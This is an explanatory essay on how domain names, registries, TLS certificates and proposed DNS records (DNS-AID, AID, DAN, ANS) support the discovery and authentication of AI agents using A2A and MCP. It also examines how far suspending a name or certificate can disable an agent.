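# Domain names, certificates and naming systems in AI agent discovery

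## How domain names and certificates lead to a service on the internet

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a task by calling tools, services or other agents. Some agents run privately on one person's computer. Others offer a service to strangers over the internet, and most of these depend on a domain name and a TLS certificate, as an ordinary website does. The domain name lets other software find the agent. The certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that name, and it lets the other software check that it has reached the right place. The agent's operator gets both from outside organisations, so an obvious way to act against a harmful agent is for those organisations to withhold them.

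The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent delegate work to another over the web. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data that a server offers. One job often involves both protocols. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes agents that accept a task over A2A and then call MCP servers to complete it. Google published A2A in April 2025, some months after the AI company Anthropic introduced MCP. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, MCP began with an application connecting to a server process on the same computer. That arrangement needs no domain name, but a remote service normally does.

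Suppose a company runs a travel-booking agent at travel.example. (Internet standards reserve .example for documentation, so nobody can register this name, but .example serves here as an ordinary top-level domain like .com.) Somebody's personal assistant needs to hand this agent a hotel booking and has only its domain name. The assistant is the client, the software that opens the connection.

### From the name to an address

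Before anyone can look up travel.example, the company, called the registrant, has to register it. The company pays a registrar, a firm that handles registrations for the public, and the registrar passes the details to the registry, the operator of .example. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) formally defines a registry as whoever decides what data goes into a zone, which is one separately administered part of the Domain Name System (DNS). The .example registry adds an entry, called the delegation, that lists the name servers responsible for travel.example. The rest of the lookup depends on this entry.

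When the assistant wants to connect, the lookup runs as follows.

1. The client passes the name to its resolver, the server that looks up names on its behalf. An internet provider, an employer or a public DNS service usually runs it. If the resolver already has a stored answer, it returns that and the lookup ends. Suppose it has none.
2. The resolver sends the question to a root server, whose address it has from a list that usually comes with the software. The root server has no record of travel.example. It replies with the name servers of the .example registry.
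3. The resolver sends the same question to one of the registry's servers, which replies with the name servers in the delegation.
4. One of travel.example's own name servers replies with an IP address, say 192.0.2.10, and a time to live (TTL), say 3,600 seconds.
5. The resolver gives the address to the client and keeps a copy. For the next hour it may repeat the answer to any of its users without asking again.

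Several organisations share the work of running the domain name system's root. The community that sets policy for the root meets in ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. IANA's *Root Zone Management* describes the daily job of assigning a manager to each top-level domain and recording the technical details of its delegation. ICANN subcontracts that job to an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, as IANA explains in its account of the contracts. Verisign maintains the root zone, and root server operators use thousands of machines around the world to answer queries.

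For action against a single agent, the root's contents matter more than its management. The root consists mainly of delegations of top-level domains such as .example. It has no entry for travel.example, so acting against that name there would mean removing .example and every other name under it.

The registrant may run the domain's name servers or leave them to the registrar or a specialist company. Whoever runs them is the DNS operator. The resolver's operator can also change some answers, for instance to keep users away from malware. Hoffman and Fujiwara call a resolver that does this a "policy-implementing resolver". Some users choose one deliberately, while others use one without knowing it.

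### From the address to a trusted connection

The client connects to 192.0.2.10, a machine that the registrant probably rents from a hosting company. It has not yet verified that this machine serves travel.example. The resolver might have given a false answer, or somebody might have diverted the traffic. Transport Layer Security (TLS) deals with this problem. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, says TLS is meant to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery between a client and a server.

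A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The client usually opens by sending the name it wants to reach and its share of the material for a joint encryption key. The server replies with its own share, its certificate, and a signature over the exchange so far. To make that signature, the server needs the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. Servers send their certificates to every visitor, so anyone can copy one, but a copy is useless without the private key. After the handshake, both sides encrypt what they send.

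Before it sends the hotel request, the client checks the certificate in three respects:

- The name. RFC Editor's *Service Identity in TLS* has terms for the two things under comparison: the client's "reference identity", here travel.example, and the server's "presented identity", the name in the certificate. They have to match.
- The dates. Every certificate has a first and a last day of validity.
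- The issuer. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate, and the client follows the signatures back to a CA on a list that came with its browser, operating system or programming library.

Some clients also check whether the CA has revoked the certificate, meaning declared it invalid before its expiry date. If a check fails, a properly written client ends the connection.

A false DNS answer can send the assistant to an impostor's machine, but the handshake then fails because the client checks the certificate against the name it started from, and the impostor has no valid certificate for travel.example. This protection works only if the client performs the checks. A programmer can switch them off in a few lines of code, and neither the CA nor the registry can prevent it.

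### How a CA checks control of a domain

A certificate is only as reliable as the check that the certificate authority (CA) makes before issuing it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* specify how a CA must make that check. The Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and of companies that supply browsers and other client software.

When the operator of travel.example wants its first certificate, its server generates a pair of keys and sends a request to a CA, often through ACME, a protocol that automates the exchange. The CA replies with a random value. The operator must publish that value somewhere only a person who controls the domain could put it, such as a DNS record under travel.example or a file at a fixed path on the website. If the CA finds the value there, it can issue the certificate. Validation by DNS record also allows the CA to certify names beneath the domain,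 such as booking.travel.example, while validation by file covers only the exact name.

Both versions rely on the DNS, since even to fetch the file the CA must first look up travel.example. This is circular, because the certificate protects the client against false DNS answers, yet the CA relies on DNS answers to issue it. An attacker who could mislead the CA for a few minutes could obtain a genuine certificate. To guard against this, the Forum has required CAs since June 2026 to confirm their results from at least four remote points on the internet, each at least 500 km from the others. The minimum rises to five on December 15, 2026. The CA may still issue the certificate if one of these points disagrees, but not if two do. If the domain uses DNSSEC, the system for signing DNS records, the CA must also verify the signatures. It must also read any CAA records, in which a registrant can state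 which CAs may issue certificates for the domain.

A CA ordinarily checks only whether the applicant controls the domain, not what the service does. A fraudster who controls travel.example therefore passes as easily as an honest travel agency. For the same reason, anyone who takes over the domain, lawfully or not, can soon get a valid certificate for it. The Forum does require each CA to have procedures for extra checks on "high risk" requests, so a CA has some room to look harder or refuse.

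The check can also be out of date. A CA may currently rely on a check up to 200 days old when it issues a certificate, and the certificate may last up to 200 days. A certificate can therefore still be in use about 400 days after the CA last confirmed control of the domain, unless the CA revokes it first. Both limits fall to 100 days in March 2027. In March 2029 they fall to 10 days for the check and 47 days for the certificate, which reduces the longest gap to 57 days.

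According to the Forum's own text, these rules bind no CA until the companies that make client software adopt and enforce them. If those companies drop a CA from their lists, the CA can still sign certificates, but the companies' software will reject them.

### Who can refuse what

| Party | What it controls | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant | The domain's records and the choice of registrar, DNS operator, host and CA | To keep the agent at the name |
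| Registrar | The registrant's account and the instructions to the registry | To register or renew the name, or to keep it in the DNS |
| Registry | The authoritative list of names under .example | To publish the delegation |
| ICANN and the bodies that run the root | The list of top-level domains | To list .example, along with every name in it |
| DNS operator | The domain's own name servers | To answer queries about the domain |
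| Resolver operator | The answers that its own users receive | To give those users the address |
| Hosting company | The machine and its network connection | To run the agent or carry its traffic |
| CA | Its signature on certificates | To issue or renew a certificate, or to let one stand |
| Supplier of client software | The list of trusted CAs and the checks on certificates | To accept a CA or a particular certificate |

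Some of these refusals affect far more people than others. When the registry withdraws a delegation, the name stops resolving for everyone once cached answers expire. A block by a resolver operator affects only that operator's users, who can often switch to another resolver.

A registrant can switch to another hosting company, DNS operator or CA and keep its name. It can usually change registrars too, although the old registrar may be able to delay the move. It cannot replace the registry, because only one organisation keeps the list for .example. If that organisation refuses to list the name, the registrant needs a different one and has to get its customers to use it.

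### Four results of an intervention

Taking an agent "offline" can mean any of four results, which can occur separately.

**Clients cannot find the agent by name.** This can happen when the registry withdraws the delegation and resolvers report that travel.example does not exist. The machine at 192.0.2.10 keeps running, and software that already has the address can still send requests to it.

**Clients refuse the connection.** The name still leads to the machine and the machine still answers, but the certificate fails a check, perhaps because it has expired and no CA will renew it. The result depends on the client, because one that ignores revocation will accept a revoked certificate until it expires.

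**Other services stop accepting the agent's identity.** The travel agent is itself a client when it buys a ticket from an airline or asks another agent for a restaurant table. Some of those services identify a caller by a key or document that it publishes under its own domain. If they can no longer confirm that link, they may reject the agent, even though its software has not changed.

**The running program stops.** Somebody shuts down the process or the machine it runs on, or cuts off the AI model the agent depends on.

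Measures on names and certificates can directly produce any of the first three results. They cannot directly stop the program, because registrars, registries and CAs have no access in those roles to the machine where it runs. Stopping it takes action by the operator, the hosting company or the supplier of the model. The program may still stop as a side effect if an operator with no customers left closes the service, or if parts of the agent fail because they reach one another through travel.example. How much this limit matters depends on the kind of harm. A fraudulent booking agent needs victims to come to it, so losing its name makes it less effective. An agent that attacks other people's systems sends requests outward, which usually requires neither a domain name nor a certificate.

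## Where A2A and MCP depend on a domain name

A2A and MCP both run over the kind of connection that the personal assistant has just made to travel.example, and both also use the domain name for their own purposes. Sometimes the name only locates a file or a server, which an operator who loses the name can move to another address. In other places the name serves as an identity, and other software records the agent, or a permission it has granted, under that name. An identity is much harder to replace because customers and partners, whom the operator does not control, must do most of the work.

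### Calling an agent over A2A

An A2A agent's skills, addresses and login requirements are listed in its agent card, a JSON file (structured text that programs can read). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways for a client to get the card: from a fixed path on the agent's domain, from an agent registry (a catalogue of agents), or from the client's own settings. According to Ghumare, every tool tries the fixed path first. In version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, that path is `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Some older guides use `agent.json`, which the project dropped in July 2025.

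The assistant therefore requests `https://travel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Suppose the card includes this list:

```json
"supportedInterfaces": [
  { "url": "https://grpc.travel.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
  { "url": "https://agents.cloudhost.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
    "tenant": "travel-42" }
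]
```

Each entry gives an endpoint, the web address where the agent accepts requests, and a binding, the format in which client and agent exchange messages. A2A has three standard bindings. The company lists its endpoints in order of preference, and the client uses the first entry whose binding it supports. If this assistant supports JSON-RPC but not gRPC, it skips the first entry and uses the second. A client that supports neither cannot send the agent requests.

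The second endpoint is on cloudhost.example, which belongs to a hosting company. A2A allows this because the field's definition does not tie the address to the domain that served the card, though in production the address must be a full HTTPS URL. In a live example, specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card is on the main site and the endpoint is at mcp.specification.website. Both hosts depend on the same domain registration, so one suspension would remove both. The sample card in the A2A specification has its endpoints, its provider's website and its login service on three separately registered domains.

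Someone trying to stop the travel agent would get different results from taking down each domain. If the registry suspends travel.example, new clients cannot get the card, but the machine behind cloudhost.example will still accept tasks from clients that already have it. If cloudhost.example disappears instead, the company changes one line in the card and new clients go to the new address. The domain that serves the card is therefore harder to do without than the domain where the agent does its work. Taking down cloudhost.example could also cut off other agents that share the same endpoint, where the hosting company uses the `tenant` value to identify which agent a request is for.

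The assistant now connects to the endpoint over HTTPS. The A2A Protocol specification requires production systems to encrypt the connection ("must"), but only recommends that clients check the server's certificate against trusted CAs ("should"). Programmers may set aside a "should" for a good reason, so an A2A client can accept a bad certificate without breaking an absolute rule, whereas a browser would normally stop. Refusing to issue a certificate may therefore be less effective at blocking an agent from such clients than at blocking an ordinary website from browsers.

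Most agents will also require clients to identify themselves. The card lists the login methods the agent accepts. The client gets its credentials separately, for example an API key from the company or a sign-in through Google, and sends them with every request. An API key might still work after the agent moves to another domain. But a careful client records that the key belongs to travel.example, and it should not send the key to an unfamiliar address just because somebody claims the travel company has moved there.

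The domain name also matters for messages sent back to the travel agent. Booking a complicated trip can take hours, so A2A lets a client register a webhook, a web address to which the other agent sends updates. When the travel agent requests tickets from an airline's agent, it may give a webhook under travel.example. If the name stops resolving, the updates fail, and the airline's agent may stop sending them after repeated attempts. The travel agent can easily check the task's status with the airline's agent at intervals instead. Ghumare notes that this works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections.

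### Agent registries and fixed settings

A client can find agents without using the fixed path. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes how a client might query an agent registry for every agent with a certain skill, such as generating images. The registry returns either complete cards or references to them. If a reference points to travel.example, the client still depends on that domain, while a complete card lets it go straight to the endpoints. A developer can also put the card or its address into the client in advance, which suits two companies that already work together.

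Both methods still need a working endpoint, whose address normally contains a domain name, but they change who can direct a client to the agent. If the company loses travel.example, it can ask an agent registry to list a card with new endpoints, but the registry can refuse. With fixed settings, each client's developer has to update the endpoints.

There is no central list through which the company could reach all its old customers. Under the discovery guide, each agent registry decides how agents register and how clients search, and Ghumare lists the lack of a standard agent registry among the gaps in version 1.0. DNS-AID, a proposal for publishing agents through DNS records, would make agents depend on the domain in another way.

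A company that changes its domain by choice can keep the old one running for a year and serve a card there that lists the new endpoints, so clients switch automatically. If the old domain is suspended, the company can't publish that card there, and its customers' software gets an error instead of the new endpoints.

### Signed agent cards

A card that reaches a client through a third party can be altered before it arrives. Ghumare describes an attack that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the endpoint, so that clients send their tasks to the attacker. An operator can sign its card so that clients can detect such changes.

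A digital signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but the same JSON data can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. So the signer first converts the card to a canonical form. It removes the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and certain fields that hold only default values. It then applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields by name, standardizes how numbers are written and removes unnecessary spaces.

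Next the signer writes a short header. In the header, `alg` names the signing algorithm and `kid` is a label for the key, such as "key-1". An optional field, `jku`, gives a web address from which a client can download the signer's public keys. The signature follows the JSON Web Signature (JWS) standard:

signature = Sign(private key, base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card))

Base64url encodes data as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. To check a card, the client removes the signature, produces the canonical form again, obtains the public key and uses both to verify the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of an endpoint. Signing is optional in A2A, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

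How much a signature adds depends on where the client gets the public key. The simplest arrangement is to download it from the agent's own domain. In Ghumare's code example, `jku` points to the host that runs the agent, and in the specification's sample both addresses are under example.com. Suppose the travel company does the same and publishes its key at `https://travel.example/jwks.json`. Once the domain is removed from the DNS, a client that needs to download the key cannot verify even a genuine card from an agent registry. If somebody else takes over the domain, they can publish a new card with a new key, and the new signature will be valid. When the card and key come from the same domain, the signature adds little to what the TLS certificate already established, because both depend on control of the name.

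The signature is more useful when the card comes from an agent registry, since the client can then check the copy against the company's published key. The client still has to confirm that the `jku` address belongs to the domain it expects, because a forger can sign a false card and point `jku` to their own key.

The client may instead already hold the key, because the specification allows clients to keep a store of keys for agents they know. Suppose the assistant saved the travel company's public key when the two first did business. The company later loses travel.example, sets up at newtravel.example and signs a new card with its old private key. The assistant can verify that card without contacting the old domain, no matter how the card reaches it. Whoever now controls travel.example cannot make a card that passes the check, because taking over the domain did not give them the private key.

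AG2, a framework for building agents, lets an operator sign a card without including a URL for the key. An example in its *card signing* documentation leaves the URL field, `jku`, empty, so the client must get the key some other way. AG2 also treats a card from an agent registry or the client's own disk as untrusted until the client has verified it. To replace a key, an operator can sign with both the old and new keys, and clients that trust either one continue to work.

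Clients that already hold an agent's key can therefore use it to recognise the agent after it moves to another domain. This lets an honest company recover from a hijacked domain, but it also lets a fraudulent agent keep its standing with existing clients after a suspension. The new card still has to reach those clients, and version 1.0 has no procedure for announcing a move. Each client's developer also has to decide in advance to identify the agent by its key and treat the domain as only its current address. Trusting the organisation behind the key is a separate decision, as Ghumare points out, and a valid signature does not settle it.

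### Signing in to a remote MCP server

Suppose the company also runs an MCP server at `https://travel.example/mcp`, where assistants can search for fares and read a customer's past bookings. The user has entered that address in the assistant's settings.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the specification dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. A server that only offers public fares might not use it. Such a server depends on its domain for its address and certificate, and moving it to another domain means changing one setting in each client. Lumar's *MCP server card*, a page of checks from a company that tests how ready websites are for agents, notes that MCP's transport rules do not require HTTPS. Some servers may therefore have no certificate.

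Past bookings are private, so this server requires authorization. MCP uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. The sign-in works as follows.

1. The assistant sends a request and the server refuses it with the status code 401, "Unauthorized". The refusal usually includes the address of the server's protected resource metadata, a small file about how to get access. If the address is missing, the assistant tries two fixed paths on travel.example.
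2. The assistant downloads the file, which lists at least one authorization server. An authorization server signs users in and issues access tokens, the strings that prove permission. The company may run its own at `https://login.travel.example` or pay an identity company to do it.
3. The assistant chooses one and downloads that server's own metadata. The file has an `issuer` field, which must be identical to the address from which the assistant started. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a file on attacker.example that names honest.example as its issuer. A client must reject it.
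4. The assistant identifies itself with a client ID. The specification favours an HTTPS URL for this purpose. The assistant's developer publishes a description of the software at that URL, and the authorization server downloads it.
5. The user signs in through a browser and approves the access. The request includes the canonical URI of the MCP server, its address in a standard form, which here is `https://travel.example/mcp`. If the reply names the issuer, the assistant compares it with the one it recorded. Even a missing slash at the end counts as a mismatch.
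6. The assistant receives an access token and sends it with every request. The MCP server must check that the token was meant for its own address and reject any other.

The pointer in the first refusal means an agent doesn't have to guess where to ask for permission. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it also means the agent can't be tricked into using the wrong authorization server. Most of this procedure is older than the July version, which the foundation says mainly refined the existing rules, tying credentials more firmly to names.

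### Moving the MCP service to a new domain

If the registry suspends travel.example and the company starts the same software with the same customer database at newtravel.example, users first have to learn the new address and enter it. The company can easily replace the protected resource metadata by republishing the file with the new addresses.

Replacing the old tokens is more trouble. The authorization server issued them for `https://travel.example/mcp`, but the new server has a different canonical URI, so each assistant must request a new token and may have to ask its user to approve access again.

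The rest depends on where the authorization server was. If an identity company runs it under its own domain, the issuer has not changed. Assistants can keep their registrations there, and users see a login page they recognise. The travel company now depends less on its own domain, but the identity company can cut it off.

If the authorization server was at login.travel.example, its issuer has to change too. The company cannot keep the old issuer, because clients compare it with the address from which they fetched the metadata, and the old address no longer works. Clients must therefore treat the new server as a different server, even if it is the same machine with the same accounts. The July list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to store their credentials under the issuer that granted them, never use them with another issuer, and register again when the authorization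 server changes. This can be easy for a client whose ID is a URL, since the new server can download the same description, but a client that the company registered by hand needs a new registration. Users also have to enter their travel.example password on an unfamiliar website, which people learn not to do.

A server may list several authorization servers, so the company could have included an outside one before it lost the domain. That helps only clients that can use the outside server, because under the Model Context Protocol each authorization server is independent and clients keep a separate registration with each.

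When the travel agent buys a ticket through an airline's MCP server, it may use `https://travel.example/client.json` as its client ID. The file at that address describes the agent, and the airline's authorization server needs it when the agent asks for new access. If the domain name is suspended, the server cannot download the file and will probably refuse the request unless it has a stored copy.

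At newtravel.example the agent has a new client ID, so it looks like a new client to the airline. Customers who had allowed the old client to act for them must give permission again, and the airline may want to repeat any checks it made on the company. The description also lists the addresses a browser may return to after the user approves. If the agent runs as a website, these are normally on its own domain and must change too. Whoever takes over travel.example can publish a new description at the old address and ask for permission under an ID the airline already knows. An ID that the airline assigned by hand still works after the domain is lost, because it need not contain the domain name.

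Authorization makes an MCP service harder to move to another domain, and the difficulty grows with the number of accounts and partners. Losing a domain hurts an established business more than a fraudster who planned to use it for two weeks. The fraudster can offer a server without authorization, has few lasting relationships to rebuild, and may already have another domain.

### Local MCP servers

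Many MCP servers still run on the user's own computer, as the first ones did. The assistant starts the server and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. This requires no DNS lookup or certificate, and the OAuth procedure does not apply. Under the MCP specification, a local server should take its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts.

Registrars, registries and CAs therefore have no control over the connection between the assistant and a local server. If a popular local server is found to copy private files, suspending its developer's domain will not stop it from running on computers where it is already installed. Users have to remove the program, or the assistant's supplier has to block it.

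Many local servers contact the internet once they are running. A local server for booking hotels might pass each search to travel.example. If that name stops resolving, the searches will fail, but the assistant can still start the server and list its tools. A program that sends stolen files to a named server also depends on that server's name. Action against the domain can interrupt the traffic, but the program stays in place and keeps whatever access the user gave it.

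### MCP Server Cards

MCP's counterpart to the agent card is the Server Card, proposed in SEP-2127 (SEP is the project's label for a numbered proposal). Published accounts of it disagree because the plans changed several times during 2026. In March, when the project set up a working group, Model Context Protocol's *Server Card Charter* listed the proposal as a draft and left undecided where clients would find a card. In August, Lumar read the draft as rejecting any location under `/.well-known/`. On September 7, *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) still described the card as a `.well-known` file and the proposal as open.

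Model Context Protocol's list of proposals now marks SEP-2127 as Final, a status it reached on October 6 according to Lumar. The resulting extension, Server Cards, has a separate maturity label, which has been Beta since October 27. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* places Server Cards in an official repository of optional extensions. A Beta extension may still change in ways that break existing software, though the project wants such changes to be rare. To become Stable, it needs an independently built client and server that work together. All extensions are off until a developer switches them on.

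The extension reserves one location for the card, the MCP server's address followed by `/server-card`. For the travel company, that is `https://travel.example/mcp/server-card`. An operator may also publish the card elsewhere. The accepted proposal discusses `/.well-known/` but doesn't recommend it. Lumar last checked the extension's discovery rules on November 25.

This location makes the Server Card less useful for discovery than A2A's card. An A2A client can start with the bare name travel.example, but a client that looks in the reserved place must already know the MCP server's full address. Both kinds of card disappear with the domain that serves them. For now, losing a Server Card does an operator little harm, because clients can use an MCP server without one. Lumar knows of no published measurement of how many Server Cards exist. The loss could matter more if the project moves the extension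 into the core specification. Model Context Protocol now plans new versions of that specification every March and September.

### How hard each step is to replace

The table assumes that travel.example has left the DNS for good, while the operator still has its machines, customer data and private keys.

| Step that uses the name | What fails | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the agent card from the fixed path | New clients that know only the domain cannot find the agent | Easy to publish elsewhere, hard to tell clients where |
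| Connecting to an A2A endpoint under the domain | Clients cannot reach that endpoint, though others in the card may work | Easy to set up again, but clients need a new card |
| Presenting a TLS certificate | The old certificate does not match a new name | Easy, since a CA can issue a new one automatically |
| Verifying a card with a key from the domain | Clients cannot download the key | Easy to publish again, but nothing links the new key location to the old agent |
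| Verifying a card with a key the client holds | Nothing | No replacement needed, though the new card must reach the client |
| Receiving updates at a webhook | Updates from other agents do not arrive | Easy, since the agent can ask for them |
| Connecting to a remote MCP server | Clients cannot reach the server | Easy for the operator, but every client needs the new address |
| Reading protected resource metadata | Clients cannot learn where to sign in | Easy, since the operator publishes the file again |
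| Using access tokens tied to the server's address | Old tokens do not fit the new address | Moderate, since each client needs a new token and users may have to approve |
| Signing in through an authorization server under the domain | Clients cannot get new tokens | Hard, since clients must accept a new issuer and users an unfamiliar login page |
| Using a client ID under the domain at other services | Those services cannot read the agent's description | Hard, since each service sees a new client and its users must approve again |
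| Reading an MCP Server Card | Clients cannot read the description of the server | Easy, and few clients are likely to depend on it yet |

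## Publishing agents through DNS records and domain-verified catalogues

An assistant that has only the name travel.example must find an IP address, connect to it and download the agent card to get a description of what the agent can do. Several groups want to put some of that information in the DNS, which can already hold more than addresses, such as a domain's mail servers or a public key. Under these proposals, a client queries its resolver about an agent and receives the endpoint and the protocol. Some proposals also supply the key that the agent should present.

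The four main proposals are DNS-AID, AID, DAN and the Agent Name Service. All of them tie the agent to a domain name, which makes losing that name more damaging.

### DNS-AID

Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *DNS for AI Discovery*, build on an existing type of DNS record called SVCB, short for service binding. Their proposal is DNS-AID. The travel company's record might look like this:

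```
booking.travel.example. 3600 IN SVCB 1 . (
    alpn="a2a" port=443 ipv4hint=192.0.2.10
    well-known=agent-card.json )
```

In this record, 3600 is the TTL and 1 is the priority. The dot after the priority means that the agent runs at the same name. A company that rents its agent from a hosting firm would put the firm's domain name there instead. The other fields give the protocol, port, IP address and agent card location. The lookup has four steps.

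1. The client asks its resolver for the SVCB record at booking.travel.example.
2. The resolver gets the record from the domain's name servers, checks the DNSSEC signatures and returns it.
3. The client asks for a second record, called TLSA, which identifies the certificate or key that the agent should present.
4. The client connects, compares the agent's certificate with the TLSA record and begins the A2A exchange.

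A client that has the company's domain name but not the agent's name starts at `_index._agents.travel.example`, which leads to the company's own list of agents. DNS-AID does not cover a client that has neither name and needs to find an agent that can book a hotel.

The TLSA record comes from an older standard, DANE (DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities). For this agent it could be:

```
_443._tcp.booking.travel.example. 3600 IN TLSA 3 1 1 8F2A61...
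```

The long value at the end, shortened here, is a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the agent's public key. The first number determines how the client uses the hash. If it is 0 or 1, the certificate must match the record and also pass the usual check against trusted CAs. If it is 2 or 3, the client accepts a matching key even if no public CA has certified it.

This would be dangerous if an attacker could forge the record, so Mozley and colleagues require DNSSEC signatures on TLSA records. They only recommend signatures for the rest of DNS-AID. In DNSSEC, the root signs a fingerprint of the .example registry's key, the registry signs a fingerprint of travel.example's key, and travel.example signs its own records. A resolver that has the root's key can check each signature in turn.

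Few domains use DANE, so by default a DNS-AID client on the open internet uses a TLSA record if it finds one and otherwise checks the certificate in the ordinary way. A client in "strict" mode refuses to connect without a matching record, but Mozley and colleagues consider this mode unsuitable as a general default today.

They also warn clients that a malicious agent can have perfectly authentic records.

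### AID

Agent Identity and Discovery (AID) is simpler. Nemethi (2026), in *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, uses a TXT record, which holds free text and which almost every DNS provider lets its customers edit. The record always sits at the label `_agent`:

```
_agent.travel.example. 300 IN TXT (
    "v=aid2;p=mcp;u=https://travel.example/mcp;"
    "k=JrQLj5P_...;a=oauth2_code;s=Hotel booking" )
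```

Here `p` is the protocol, `u` is the endpoint, `a` is the login method and `k` is an optional public key, again shortened. The client proceeds as follows.

1. It asks for the TXT record at exactly `_agent.travel.example`. It must not try a parent domain if it finds nothing.
2. It picks the newest version of the format that it supports. If two valid records of that version exist, it stops, because it cannot tell which one the operator meant.
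3. If the record contains a key, the client sends the endpoint a random value. The agent signs that value together with details of the request, and the client checks the signature against the key from the DNS.
4. It then starts MCP, or whichever protocol the record names.

If there is no DNS record, the client may look for a file at `/.well-known/agent` on the same host. This helps a company whose DNS provider makes editing records difficult, but not a company that has lost the domain.

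Any domain can pass the signature test in step 3 by publishing a record with the travel company's endpoint and key, because the real agent answers the test. A fraudster could use this to suggest a partnership that does not exist. AID now lets the client send the domain it started from and ask the agent to include that domain in the signature. Only clients that require this are protected.

AID keeps the ordinary certificate check, so its key supplements the CA's signature. Nemethi also defines no procedure for an old key to approve a new one. A client that has stored the old key can detect the change and, depending on its settings, either warn the user or refuse to continue. If somebody takes over travel.example and publishes a new key, first-time clients will accept it, but a returning client with strict settings will not.

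### DAN and the Verisign study

*DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new types of DNS record. AIDISCA describes one agent, and AIINDEX lists the agents that a domain's owner wants to advertise. The proposal comes from four employees of Verisign, which operates the .com registry and earns a fee on every .com registration and renewal.

```
travel.example. 60 IN AIINDEX (
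    booking._agents.travel.example. )

booking._agents.travel.example. 60 IN AIDISCA (
    1 3 1 1
    "hotel-booking,itinerary"
    "https://travel.example/mcp"
    12AB34CD56EF... )
```

In the second record, the first 1 stands for MCP. The next three numbers are read as in a TLSA record, so the 3 means that the client should accept the key without a public CA. The agent's capabilities, its endpoint and the hash of its key come next.

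A client that knows only the domain asks for the AIINDEX record, chooses an agent from the list and asks for that agent's AIDISCA record. A client that already knows the agent's name skips the first lookup. The client must discard either answer if it fails DNSSEC validation. It then connects to the endpoint and compares the key. DNS-AID needs a separate lookup for the key, whereas DAN delivers everything in one record, so a client never receives only part of the information. However, DNS software and providers have to add support for DAN's two new record types.

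A single record has to fit in a small message. DNS mostly runs over UDP, which sends each message without first setting up a connection, and operators aim to keep answers within 1,232 bytes so that networks don't have to split them. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent's record would fit.

They could not find enough live agents to measure, so they used stand-ins. For endpoints they took 119,757 distinct web addresses from a public directory of programming interfaces. For capabilities they took 62,739 entries from a collection of MCP servers and searched the source code for the names of tools. They then added up the parts of a fairly large record:

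| Part of the message | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Endpoint, longer than 90% of those in the data | 108 |
| Capabilities, as 19 tool names of 26 characters each | 494 |
| Protocol | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature, using the bulkier of two common methods | 296 |
| Hash of the certificate, with its control fields | 35 |
| Message header, names and other DNS fields | 86 |
| **Total** | **1,026** |

The total is 83% of the target, and the more compact signature method would reduce it to 834 bytes. The DAN draft cites the study for the stronger claim that the necessary metadata takes up less than half of the limit. That is true of the first three rows, which total 609 bytes, but a resolver has to receive the whole message.

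The estimate is reasonable but limited. The search found tool names in only 13,607 of the MCP entries, or 21.7%, and could not detect tools that a server creates while running. Among servers with detectable tools, the largest 1% had tool names totalling at least 1,918 characters, which is more than the entire target. An agent that offers both MCP and A2A would have two AIDISCA records at the same name, and the DNS returns both together. If each were as large as the one in the table, the answer would exceed 1,600 bytes. Resolvers could still find such agents by fetching the long answers over TCP, which is slower because it sets up a connection first.

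Seethiraju and colleagues list three criteria for judging a discovery system: the size of its metadata, the number of lookups and the speed of the whole transaction. They measured only the metadata size, so their study is evidence that a record can fit in a message. They did not deploy DAN or test its security.

### Agent Name Service

Version 2 of the Agent Name Service (ANS) adds a registration authority, an organisation that checks agents before they appear (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*). It checks control of the domain through ACME, as many certificate authorities do, and then issues two certificates, one for the web server and one for the agent.

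A client that wants to use the agent has more to collect than under DAN. As Seethiraju and colleagues describe the sequence, it works like this:

1. The client takes the domain name out of the agent's ANS name and looks it up in the DNS.
2. It fetches the agent's TLSA record, in the format shown above for DNS-AID, and several other DNS records.
3. It contacts the ANS agent registry that those records specify and gets the remaining information there.

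The extra steps take time, and if one fails, the client can be left with partial information. ANS also lets a registration authority decline to register the travel agent, even though the company still holds travel.example. A company with a domain can publish its agent through DNS-AID, AID or DAN without asking anyone else.

### How DANE changes control

With an ordinary certificate, the key and the address depend on different organisations. If the registry suspends travel.example, the certificate stays valid until it expires or the CA revokes it. An assistant that saved the address 192.0.2.10 can still connect and confirm that the machine holds a certified key for travel.example.

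If the company instead relies on DANE alone, with the record's usage field set to 3 and no certificate from a public CA, the agent's address and key hash are in the same part of the DNS. Once the registry withdraws the delegation and cached copies expire, a client can no longer look up either. A saved IP address is of little use unless the client also saved the hash, because it otherwise has nothing to check the agent's key against.

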